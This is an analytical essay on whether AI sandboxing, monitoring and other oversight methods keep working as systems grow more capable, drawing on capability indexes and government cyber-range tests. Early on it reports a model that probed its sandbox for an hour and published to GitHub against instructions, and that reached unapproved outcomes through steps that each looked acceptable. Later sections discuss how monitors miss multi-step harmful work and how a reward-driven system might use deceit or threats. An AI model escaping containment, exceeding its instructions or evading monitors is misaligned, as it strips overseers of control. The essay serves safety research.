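# Whether containment and oversight methods carry over from weaker to more capable AI systems

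## What it means for a safety method to carry over to a more capable system

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) limit and supervise their systems by running them in restricted software environments, withholding access to networks and accounts, and having people or other programs check their work. They developed these methods around the systems of the time, and researchers disagree about how long the methods will keep working as systems improve. One common and reassuring view is that today's methods should work on far more capable systems too, perhaps with adjustments, because intelligence varies by degree and people already confine animals and supervise experts who know more than they do. The disagreement matters in practice because much more capable systems may arrive soon. In a September 2026 essay, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, described further capability jumps "of equal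 or larger magnitude" as likely within a few years if development stays on its present path.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how two safeguards fell short with a model built to work alone on hard problems for very long periods. The first was a sandbox, a closed software environment that restricts what a program can reach. Earlier models that ran into its limits stopped and went back to the user, but the new model often kept trying. In one internal test, it was told to post its results only on the messaging service Slack, but the public benchmark it was working on asked entrants to publish on the code-sharing site GitHub. The model spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published on GitHub. The second safeguard checked single actions, blocking forbidden ones and referring sensitive ones to the user. The model could still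 reach an outcome nobody would have approved through steps that each looked acceptable.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads a whole session and can halt it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged the rest to be of low severity and resumed limited access. This is a developer's account of its own product after a few weeks of renewed use. Still, it seems clear that a sandbox and a reviewer adequate for one model were inadequate for the next. The sandbox presumably had weaknesses all along that no earlier model had found.

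### Containment, oversight and alignment

Containment, or boxing, limits what a system can reach or affect, regardless of its goals. Oversight means observing and judging a system's outputs or actions, with the power to correct or stop it. Carlsmith's *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* illustrates the difference with a prison, where the bars are a static part of the environment and the guards have to notice something and respond. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter condition for oversight of AI research, which is that the overseer must both understand the process and exercise informed control over it. By that standard, a manager who has authority over a system but approves its every request unread provides very little oversight.

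Alignment, a third approach, is the attempt to give a system the aims its developers intend. An aligned system would not look for a way past the sandbox. The extra training OpenAI gave its model is an alignment method, while the new monitor is a form of oversight.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew an older and coarser line in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He starts from the principal-agent problem, the familiar difficulty of getting an employee to do what the employer wants, and argues that developers face a second version of it with their AI systems. Watching how a system behaves will not settle the matter, in his view, so he looks to two families of methods. One is capability control, which limits what a system can do. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group guide to the book, lists its main forms:

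- boxing;
- incentives that make cooperation pay for the system;
- "stunting", which holds down its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which are tests run without the system's knowledge that lead to a shutdown if it crosses some boundary.

The other family is motivation selection. *Motivation selection method*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes it as influencing what the AI wants to do. One example is writing goals directly into the system.

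Containment falls under capability control, and alignment is roughly motivation selection. Oversight does not fit on one side. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a long statement of Google DeepMind's plans, use it twice. During training, good judgments of a model's outputs help to shape its aims. Once the model is running, monitoring serves as a second line of defence in case the training failed. (The word "control" causes some confusion in this literature. Shah and colleagues use "AI control" for that second line, whereas older writing often uses it for what people now call alignment.)

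According to a summary on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom thinks developers must have either of his two kinds of method in place before a system becomes superintelligent, meaning that it greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. After that, it may be impossible to constrain. Developers therefore have to build and test their methods on systems weaker than the ones the methods must eventually constrain.

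### Absolute ability and the capability gap

A system's capability level is how well it performs over a stated range of tasks. Shah and colleagues, for example, plan for systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, and they leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. Such a level is a profile of performance across tasks, and reducing it to a single number assumes that one scale fits them all. Paul Christiano rejects this assumption in *Scalable AI control*, where he writes that he sees no unified spectrum of capability along which AI is steadily moving.

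The capability gap is the difference in capability between an AI system and its overseer, which may be a person, a team with good tools, or another AI system. It differs from what Chan and colleagues call the "oversight gap", the shortfall between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. An AI system that writes ten times as much code can widen the oversight gap even if it is no cleverer than before.

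Whether containment holds depends on the system's absolute ability to find and use a weakness in the barrier. Once the barrier is up, the intelligence of the people outside makes no difference. In oversight, a reviewer's chance of catching bad work depends mainly on the gap in ability between the reviewer and the system.

To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose reviewers and AI systems are rated on one ability scale from 0 to 100. Defeating a certain sandbox takes an ability of 70, while a reviewer can follow work by a system up to 20 points above the reviewer's own level.

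| System | Reviewer | Gap | Sandbox | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 10 | holds | works |
| 65 | 40 | 25 | holds | fails |
| 75 | 65 | 10 | fails | works |

In the last row, the reviewer has improved as much as the system since the first row, so review works as well as it did then, but the sandbox still fails. A failing sandbox and a reviewer who can no longer follow the system's work are therefore separate problems, and fixing one does not fix the other.

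In practice, people can strengthen a barrier, and its quality depends on the skill of those who built it. Oversight depends on scale, speed and cost as well as the gap between overseer and system. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to become harder as the gap widens, "especially at machine scale and speed". Carlsmith points out that even an overseer able to recognise every bad action may be too expensive to use on enough of them, or too slow to stop them.

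The distinction also affects what researchers can test in advance. They cannot yet try a method on a superintelligence, but they can easily create a capability gap between two weaker systems. Christiano suggests a game in which one AI system assists another that has far less computing power, so that experimenters can watch a weak party try to direct a strong one. He doubts that such games will be enough, partly because some difficulties may come from the assistant's absolute capability and would not appear with two modest systems.

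### Three claims behind the word "transfer"

A safety method transfers if it works at one capability level and also at a higher one. People who say a method transfers may mean any of three things.

The strongest claim is unchanged transfer, meaning that the same method works on the more capable system without modification. OpenAI's sandbox and its check on single actions both failed to transfer unchanged from one generation of models to the next. Unchanged transfer is easy to achieve if the system doesn't have to stay useful. Christiano gives the example of a car that learns to drive by copying a human expert. However good the learning software becomes, the car will never drive much better than a person, and it will even copy the fraction of a second people take to react to brake lights. The method stays as safe as it was but falls further behind what the technology could do. A box that lets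 nothing out has the same defect. A claim of transfer is therefore worth making only if "works" means that the method prevents harm and leaves the system worth using.

Strengthened transfer is a more modest kind, in which the same type of method keeps working after people improve it, as when OpenAI replaced a check on single actions with a monitor of whole sessions. If the standard is loose enough, almost any method meets it, because its defenders can call whatever replaces it a stronger version of the same method. Christiano addresses this by asking how much work the strengthening takes. He would accept a technique that made future systems 1% harder to deploy, or one that needed a constant amount of work for each new problem. He would not call a technique scalable if keeping it working required insights that nobody has had yet, or an amount of work that was large relative to all AI research.

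His example of a technique that fails is a learning system whose user presses a button to reward it. This works while the tasks are simple. Once the system is better at planning parties than the user is at judging the plans, the user ends up rewarding plans that look good, whether or not they are good. And because the system pursues the reward itself, it finds new ways to get the button pressed as it becomes more capable, including deceit and threats. Each gain in capability then requires further repairs to the method.

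In stepwise transfer, people use safeguards that work at one level of capability to develop and check safeguards for a slightly higher level, then repeat the process. No single method has to work at every level, and the last may have little in common with the first. Carlsmith has something like this in mind for the hardest case. He expects that closing off a superintelligence's routes to power would itself take work of superhuman quality, and suggests that people might obtain that work by bootstrapping from weaker or more specialised systems.

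Shah and colleagues also plan in steps, relying on an assumption they call approximate continuity. Under this assumption, gradual increases in the inputs to AI, such as computing power and research effort, will not produce large sudden jumps in general capability. They can then test their approach as systems improve and prepare for the next several increases in scale, without needing a method that would withstand an arbitrarily capable system. The assumption doesn't limit how fast capability grows in calendar time, and they think it plausible that AI systems doing AI research will shorten the time available for each round of testing.

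### The transfer argument

The reassuring view described at the outset combines ideas that different people hold for different reasons, and no single author states it whole. Reconstructed, it has four premises:

1. Intelligence lies on one continuous scale, so that animals, people, present AI systems and future ones differ only in degree.
2. A small gain in capability costs a safety method only a little of its effectiveness.
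3. Animals and human institutions show control working across differences in ability.
4. People notice losses of effectiveness and repair them before the next gain in capability.

The conclusion is that methods which contain or oversee today's systems will go on working, with adjustments, on far more capable ones.

The argument assumes that intelligence can be measured on a single scale. Without that premise, "slightly more capable" has no clear meaning, and success in controlling a dog would not obviously bear on controlling a machine. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* contains a weaker version of the premise, in which products form a series. The company once pictured the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system with human-level ability across most tasks, as a sudden break, but now regards the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems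 of increasing usefulness". Stepwise transfer needs the single scale because it determines which system comes next and how large the step is. The other two claims need it whenever someone extends them from observed cases to systems that do not yet exist.

The premise of small losses is about how well a safety method works as capability increases. It differs from the approximate continuity of Shah and colleagues, which is about how capability changes with computing power and research effort, and a person could accept either claim and reject the other. The premise also has to hold separately for barriers and for reviewers, because they depend on different quantities.

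Unchanged transfer requires the total loss in effectiveness to stay small over the whole increase in capability. Suppose that at each step up in capability, a monitor misses 1% of the harmful actions it would otherwise have caught. After fifty steps without repair, it catches about 60% of what it caught at the start (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). Stepwise transfer requires only that the loss at each step be small enough to repair.

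The precedents are meant to show that control is possible at all despite a large difference in ability. They mostly support strengthened transfer, since cages, contracts and audits are methods that people have improved over a long time. On the institutional side, *Superintelligence 13* reports the economist Robin Hanson's view that people trust their neighbours because shared institutions keep the peace, whether or not the neighbours have the same values, and that AI systems could live under those institutions too. Stepwise transfer doesn't need precedents if its own checks are good enough.

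Repair keeps small losses from piling up. The technology writer Kevin Kelly, quoted in the same guide, says that machines will make mistakes, even big ones, as people do, and "we keep correcting them". OpenAI's stated policy is that, in a world of continuous progress, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, although the company also calls insights from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Unchanged transfer does not depend on repair, because the method stays the same. Strengthened transfer depends on it in part, since somebody must notice that the old version no longer suffices. Stepwise transfer depends on it entirely, and repair is possible only if people can see each failure and are still able to act afterward.

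## Whether intelligence lies on one continuous scale

The premise that intelligence lies on one continuous scale combines three claims, and people often treat evidence for one as evidence for all three. *Continuity* is the claim that minds differ only by degree, and that no wholly new kind of ability appears at any point. *Ranking* is the claim that of any two minds, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. *Prediction* is the claim that a mind's place on the scale shows roughly how well it will do at tasks nobody has yet given it.

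Intelligence may vary continuously, systems may be rankable by it, and a system's score may predict its abilities, but none of these claims follows from the others. Rectangles vary continuously in height and width, but that does not settle whether a tall, thin one ranks above a short, wide one. A decathlon ranks athletes by total points, but the total is a poor guide to who will win the javelin. The argument that safety methods carry over to more capable systems needs continuity to rule out a break at which the methods stop working, ranking to identify which system comes next, and prediction to infer that a system with a slightly higher score will be only slightly harder to contain or oversee.

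### The line from mouse to Einstein

The best-known illustration of the claim that intelligence can be ranked on one scale comes from *My Childhood Role Model*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. He draws a horizontal line with a mouse and a chimpanzee near the left end, then the "village idiot" and Einstein close together, and a long empty stretch to the right. He argues that people mistake the short human segment for the whole scale because they deal socially only with other people. Einstein and the village idiot have the same brain parts and differ, perhaps, by minor genetic adjustments, while the chimpanzee's brain design is much further from both.

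Bostrom uses a similar line to describe AI progress in *Superintelligence*. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, quote him placing the best AI of his day far below the human baseline on any reasonable measure of general ability. He then describes a machine matching one person, later all of humanity combined, and finally going far beyond that. He acknowledges that abilities are uneven, mentioning that bats interpret sonar better than people do and that calculators are better at arithmetic. But he treats these as narrow skills, separate from the general intelligence that the line is meant to show.

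Both writers drew intelligence as a line to argue that AI could pass the human level quickly and go far beyond it. People who make the transfer argument use the same scale to reach a nearly opposite, more reassuring conclusion.

Psychology offers some evidence that such a scale exists. Since Charles Spearman's work in the early twentieth century, researchers have found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A single statistical factor, *g*, usually accounts for a large part of the variation in a set of tests. Researchers have reported similar patterns, generally weaker and less consistent, within some animal species and across primates. These findings support predictions within the tested population. They don't show that the factor in mice measures the same thing as the factor in people, so they don't establish that mice and people belong on one scale.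 Chilson and Schwitzgebel make the same objection about machines. Solving IQ-test puzzles may go along with a wider set of abilities in humans, but a language model's above-average score shows only that it can solve the puzzles.

### One number for many AI tests

For AI systems, the best evidence of a common scale comes from benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A single benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, and most become too easy within months or years. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many of them by assuming that each AI model has one capability value and each benchmark one difficulty value. They predict the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* as

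score(m, b) = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b sets how steeply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. One more unit of capability raises the expected score to about 73% if α_b is 1, and to about 88% if it is 2. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models and benchmarks that overlap with both.

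Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes a rescaled version as the Epoch Capabilities Index. It sets the scale by assigning 130 to an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 150 to GPT-5, and explains that values are meaningful only in comparison with one another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set the record of 174 in November 2026. The previous high was 169, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

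A single number for each AI model's capability fits benchmark results surprisingly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues report an average R² of 0.81 between predicted and actual results, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Their statistical model had already been fitted to those scores, so this figure mainly shows how well one number summarises known results, rather than how well it predicts new ones. A better test used a measure from outside the set of benchmarks, the length of task (in human working time) that an AI model can complete at a given success rate. Ho and colleagues used some of the AI models to relate capability to the logarithm of this length, then tested the relationship on the rest. They report an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the individual benchmarks with enough data to compare.

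This agreement supports the prediction claim, but part of it presumably reflects general progress over time, since newer models tend to be better than older ones at almost everything. Ho and colleagues also write that the single-number assumption is "of course not the case" and that they adopted it for simplicity. They found that several Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one involving images, while some of Google's Gemini models showed the reverse. They also cite an analysis of much the same data in which two components explained most of the variation. One roughly matched general capability, and the other corresponded to strong coding combined with poor vision and mathematics.

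Because of this unevenness, which of two models ranks higher can depend on the kind of work. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported scores on the general index of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, though Epoch has since re-estimated these general values. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index, but on the software engineering version it scored 164 and Fable 5.1 scored 167.

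The index also does not settle what counts as a small difference in capability. Epoch AI treats its scale as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but it warns that other quantities need not rise in proportion. When the index was launched, a gain of five points corresponded to roughly a doubling in the length of task a model could complete. The same progress therefore looks like a modest, steady climb on the index and like repeated doubling in task length. Applying the premise that a small gain in capability only slightly weakens a safety method requires choosing between these descriptions, and the index gives no basis for the choice. It also does not cover mice, dogs or people, so it cannot show where AI systems fall relative to the animals on Yudkowsky's line.

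### Strange intelligence and the choice of weights

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the claim that intelligence can be ranked on a single scale. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which makes it a matter of degree along a very large number of dimensions. To reduce it to one number, someone would have to list the kinds of task that matter, weight them, score the system on each, and combine the results. One such procedure might yield an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally reasonable one would give a very different figure. Using humans as the standard doesn't help, because it favours whatever humans happen to be good at. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why the standard should not instead be apes, which presumably also have general intelligence despite being bad at human tasks such as spelling.

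AI has been called "strange intelligence" because it combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns that people are not used to. An image classifier may recognise objects under a huge range of conditions and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. If intelligence lay on a single scale, such an absurd mistake would suggest a very weak system. If abilities are separate, it shows only a blind spot, which people also have, as optical illusions demonstrate. Jose Hernandez-Orallo, who studies the measurement of intelligence, took a similar view in *Warning! Intelligence Not Included* (2017), describing intelligence as a conglomerate of behavioural features for which the animal kingdom offers no gold standard.

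Published rankings support the point about weights. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), by Artificial Analysis, which runs its own combined index, gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59 and describes GPT-6 Astra as level with a model at 57. Bogaart and colleagues, using Epoch's index, estimate a 72% probability that Astra is more capable than Opus 5.5. The two indexes therefore order the same pair differently. In the Artificial Analysis figures, Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first overall, but the much cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which trails at least four models in the general index, scores 78 to Fable's 75 on an early robotics test.

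A third measure produces an even larger disagreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed comparing models by perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts held-out text after its initial training, before developers train it further to follow instructions and reason. As the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 barely differ on this measure, although almost three years separate them. Ho and colleagues had put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5, an earlier model than GPT-5.2, at 2.65, a very large difference on their scale. Mowshowitz thinks perplexity barely changed because nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from the later stages of training, which perplexity does not measure.

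Still, not every ranking is arbitrary. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that a single scale loses much information to the extent that the correlations between abilities are weak. If all abilities rose together, any sensible weights would produce the same order. Among present models the correlations seem fairly strong, so the choice of weights matters mainly when two systems are close. For example, no plausible weighting of ordinary benchmarks would put GPT-4 above GPT-6 Astra.

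The transfer argument relies on comparing one system with a slightly more capable one, and for such pairs the choice of tests can change which system ranks higher. The correlations may also result from how companies now build their models. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect the unevenness to last as long as AI systems differ in design from human minds. If they are right, an evaluator who sees a system fail at counting learns little about whether it could find a weakness in a sandbox.

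### Intelligence, tools and power

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raise a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can change their surroundings far more because they have inherited knowledge and technology. Even a good scale of intelligence would therefore be a poor guide to how much a system could do in the world. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, quotes them as calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

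Recent test results give some support to the point about tools. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, with the test's standard software, and 99.9% with a specialised layer of software around it. A capability level therefore describes a model together with its tools. The same is true of an overseer, so comparing a person who has good tools with an AI system that lacks them would misstate the capability gap.

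The stronger conclusion seems to me to go too far. Someone could still rank models together with their tools, so the observation does not by itself refute a scale. Nor is superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense, incoherent for want of one. An evaluator could check whether a system meets his definition one domain at a time, without adding anything up. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction still matters for containment, because a system's access to accounts, networks and equipment can change while its intelligence stays the same. (Their proposals for controlling AI through institutions are a separate matter.)

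### Whether humans differ from other animals in kind

Charles Darwin wrote in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals, though great, is one of degree and not of kind. The psychologists Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli disputed this in a 2008 paper, "Darwin's mistake". They accept that many animals notice relations they can perceive, such as two objects looking alike. But they argue that only humans reason well about relations between relations, as in analogies, or about unobservable causes and mental states.

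In one kind of experiment, an animal sees a pair of identical shapes and has to choose between two pairs of new shapes, one identical and one mismatched. The identical pair is correct because it has the same relation between its shapes as the first pair, even though the shapes themselves are different. Baboons and pigeons have succeeded at versions with many small pictures in each display. Penn and his colleagues think the animals may be responding to how varied a display looks, which would not require understanding sameness itself.

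The journal published the paper alongside many replies. Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton argued that studies of rooks and scrub-jays are better explained if the birds do represent things they can't observe. Dedre Gentner and Stella Christie agreed that human relational reasoning is exceptional, but held that it needs a system of symbols such as language. Penn and his colleagues thought the gap between human and animal minds was too deep for language or culture alone to explain.

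The dispute is partly about words. Penn and his colleagues describe a discontinuity in the *degree* to which animals approximate a certain kind of symbolic reasoning, so both sides could agree that ability rises very steeply and still disagree about whether to call the rise a break. The distinction may matter little for a safety method, since a steep enough rise could make the method fail just as a break would.

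Another view is that humans gained their advantage by acquiring language, a step that can be taken only once. Early humans may have been only somewhat cleverer than other primates until language let them build on one another's ideas. If so, the gap between chimpanzees and people would be little evidence of how far a machine could surpass people. The physicist David Deutsch makes a more sweeping claim in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that people can already create explanations of anything that can be explained, so no higher kind of mind exists and other minds could surpass ours only in speed and memory.

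Speed and memory could still make an enormous difference. Ten thousand copies of a gifted scientist, each thinking ten thousand times faster than a person, would be hard to oversee even if no single thought was beyond human understanding. AI systems can also copy what they have learned directly to each other, while people have to teach each other slowly and imperfectly. Where an advantage comes from numbers and communication, though, overseers can keep the copies apart, an option they would lack against a single overwhelming mind.

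If language was the only break in the scale of intelligence, present language models are arguably already on the human side of it. That makes continuity from here upward more plausible, which supports the transfer argument. But the same assumption places animals on the other side of the break, which weakens human control of animals as a precedent for controlling AI.

### How wide the human range is

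Yudkowsky recalls that when he showed his diagram at a conference in 2006, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter objected that Einstein should be "way off on the right". Yudkowsky also cites the researcher Carl Shulman's remark that some academics seem to space the line evenly, with a college professor well above the average human and Einstein beyond even a "transhuman".

Hofstadter's side has a good case if intelligence is judged by performance. In mathematics, programming, music or chess, the typical practitioner often seems closer to a beginner than to the best in the world. Most people could not have contributed anything useful to the discovery of general relativity. The history of game-playing machines also suggests a wide range of human ability. Chess programs could beat some amateurs in the late 1960s, but no machine defeated the reigning world champion in a match until 1997.

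Yudkowsky, however, was comparing brain designs, and people with nearly identical brain designs can differ greatly in what they achieve. He and Hofstadter can therefore both be right. They place Einstein differently because the scale has no agreed unit, which is a reason to doubt that it is a single scale.

The width of the range of human ability matters for oversight. If the range is wide, developers can call on better reviewers as systems improve, and learn something at each stage. If it is narrow, a system could go from matching a weak human reviewer to surpassing the best in a few steps, though the width alone does not determine how long those steps would take.

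### Two systems and three abilities

The practical difficulty is easier to see with two imaginary systems, scored from 0 to 100 on three abilities.

| Ability | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Writing software | 90 | 60 |
| Proving theorems | 80 | 60 |
| Finding security flaws | 50 | 75 |
| Average, equal weights | 73 | 65 |

A is better at two of the abilities and B at the third, so which one ranks higher overall depends on how the abilities are weighted. With equal weights, A leads. If finding security flaws counts for half the total and the other two abilities for a quarter each, both systems score 67.5, and any more weight on security puts B ahead. The scores in the table don't determine which weights are correct.

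Suppose that B reviews A's software, checking only whether A has left a security flaw in it. B is weaker on the equal-weight average and could not have written the software as well, but it is much better at the one ability the check requires and may well catch flaws that A would miss. If A reviews B's software instead, the overseer is stronger on average but still unsuitable, because B could leave a flaw that A is not good enough to find. In both cases, a capability gap calculated from the averages would wrongly suggest that A is better suited to the check.

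Containment has the same problem. If escaping a sandbox requires a score of 70 in finding security flaws, the sandbox will contain A but not B, even though A has the higher average. A developer who tested the sandbox on A and then put B in it, assuming B was less capable because of its lower average, would be taking a serious risk.

Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low general score despite being very capable in its field. It publishes a separate index of cyber ability, which uses many tests that the general index leaves out. Bogaart and colleagues report that in Epoch's controlled tests, GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, produced working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Such attacks had previously required considerable time and expertise, or special access to leading models. The fact that a model is behind the leaders overall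 is therefore poor evidence that a software barrier will contain it.

### The version of the premise that survives

A modest form of the premise holds despite these objections. Among AI systems built in broadly similar ways, abilities over a stated range of tasks vary by degree and tend to rise together, so a large difference in general capability is informative. And if one system is at least as good as another at every relevant task and better at some, it is more capable however the tasks are weighted, provided every weight is positive.

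That is enough to rank a superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, above people and present AI systems. Critics of the single scale therefore cannot easily dismiss the possibility of superintelligence, although Chilson and Schwitzgebel think a system with superhuman strengths and lasting weaknesses is much more likely.

The modest form does not put animals, people and machines on a common scale. It also does not guarantee that a model with a slightly higher general score is only slightly better at defeating a particular barrier or getting bad work past a particular reviewer. Developers have to measure those abilities directly, and even then a small gain in one may greatly affect whether the safeguard works.

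## Whether gradual gains in capability mean gradual loss of control

Even if capability lies on one continuous scale, the transfer argument still needs its second premise, that a small gain in capability makes a safety method only slightly less effective. Continuity alone does not guarantee this, because there can be threshold effects, in which a gradual change in a cause produces a sharp change in an outcome. For example, a river can rise a centimetre at a time for a week while the town behind its levee stays dry, then flood the town when it rises a few centimetres more.

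In mathematics, a function is continuous if the change in its output can be made as small as desired by making the change in its input small enough. The definition sets no limit on how small the input change may have to be, so a continuous function can rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1 over a very short distance. The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit illustrates this in the essay *Continuity Assumptions* with drawings of two cliffs, one that is a true step and another that looks like a step from far away but is a steep slope up close.

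A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Continuity Assumptions* mentions a stronger condition, Lipschitz continuity, which puts a limit on the slope:

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ K · |x − y| for some fixed number K.

Let K be the most that a system's chance of defeating a safeguard can rise per unit of capability, and suppose that successive models are five units apart. If K is 0.01, each new model adds at most five percentage points to the chance of failure, and developers can watch the safeguard weaken. If K is 0.5, one new model could take the safeguard from secure to useless. The premise that each loss is small therefore requires K times the distance between successive models to be small.

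### A task with twenty steps

Success rates often rise steeply with capability when a task has many steps. Suppose defeating a barrier takes 20 steps in a row, a system completes each with probability p, and one failure ends the attempt. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all of them is p^20. Over 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p^20)^100.

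| Success per step (p) | One attempt | At least one success in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 1 in a million | 0.01% |
| 0.6 | 0.004% | 0.4% |
| 0.7 | 0.08% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1.2% | 69% |
| 0.9 | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 0.95 | 36% | over 99.9% |

Over the first few rows, the system improves a great deal but the chance of a breach barely rises. Then, as p goes from 0.7 to 0.8, the chance of a breach in 100 attempts jumps from 8% to 69%. A small test could easily miss this change. An evaluator who ran ten trials at p = 0.8 would have an 89% chance of seeing no breach, and might conclude that the barrier was sound.

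Real tasks rarely meet these assumptions. Retries make the barrier fail sooner. If the system can try each step three times before the attempt ends, then at p = 0.5 it gets past each step 87.5% of the time and completes the whole task about 7% of the time, compared with one time in a million without retries. Multiple possible routes have a similar effect.

The threshold can disappear if some steps are much harder than others. If 19 of 20 steps each succeed 99% of the time and only one is hard, the chance of overall success is about 0.83 times the chance of passing the hard step, so it rises in proportion as the system gets better at that step.

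Steps may also succeed or fail together, because the same understanding may be enough for all of them. In the extreme case, the system completes the whole task with probability p, so at p = 0.8 it succeeds in 80% of attempts, compared with 1.2% if the steps were independent. Dependence between attempts makes the barrier more effective, since making a hundred attempts doesn't help the system if they all fail for the same reason.

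People may also notice failed attempts. If they notice one in ten and shut the system down permanently when they do, the system's chance of ever getting through falls from 69% to about 10% at p = 0.8, and from near certainty to 58% at p = 0.9. The barrier still weakens as the system improves, but much less abruptly, which is a good reason to combine containment with oversight.

Oversight has a threshold of its own. A monitor that needs to catch only one of 20 harmful steps benefits from the same arithmetic in reverse. If it has a 20% chance of catching each step, independently of the others, it misses the whole sequence only 1.2% of the time. If a more capable system hides its work better and the chance per step drops to 5%, the monitor misses 36% of sequences, about thirty times as many. (A blind spot that covers all 20 steps would be worse still.)

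### Results from simulated networks

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has measured something close to the twenty-step case. It built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. AISI estimates the attack would take a person 20 hours.

In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 and was the first to complete all 32, in 3 of 10 runs. The following month, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of Mythos Preview completed all 32 in 6 of 10 runs. It was also the first model to complete a second network, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI noted that capability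 can jump noticeably between versions of a single model, without a new release.

Mythos Preview completed less than 40% more steps on average than Opus 4.6, but the rate of completed attacks rose from zero to 30% and then to 60%. A rough calculation suggests that such a rise requires little improvement per step. If the steps were independent and equally hard, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95% per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 98%. Those rates predict complete attacks in roughly 22% and 46% of runs, in both cases more than the model achieved. The shortfall may mean that some of the later steps are harder than the rest, but ten runs per model are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

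The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that in later AISI tests, two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly completed the full simulation. AISI had meanwhile been building harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). It has stronger defences than The Last Ones, and its builders deliberately left no way in.

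AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the cybersecurity simulation Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both Astra models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra and 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

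The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. Mathur reports that a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended, although they had no login credentials. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation, and are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. Attacking a network is also a different task from escaping a sandbox, although the two require many of the same skills.

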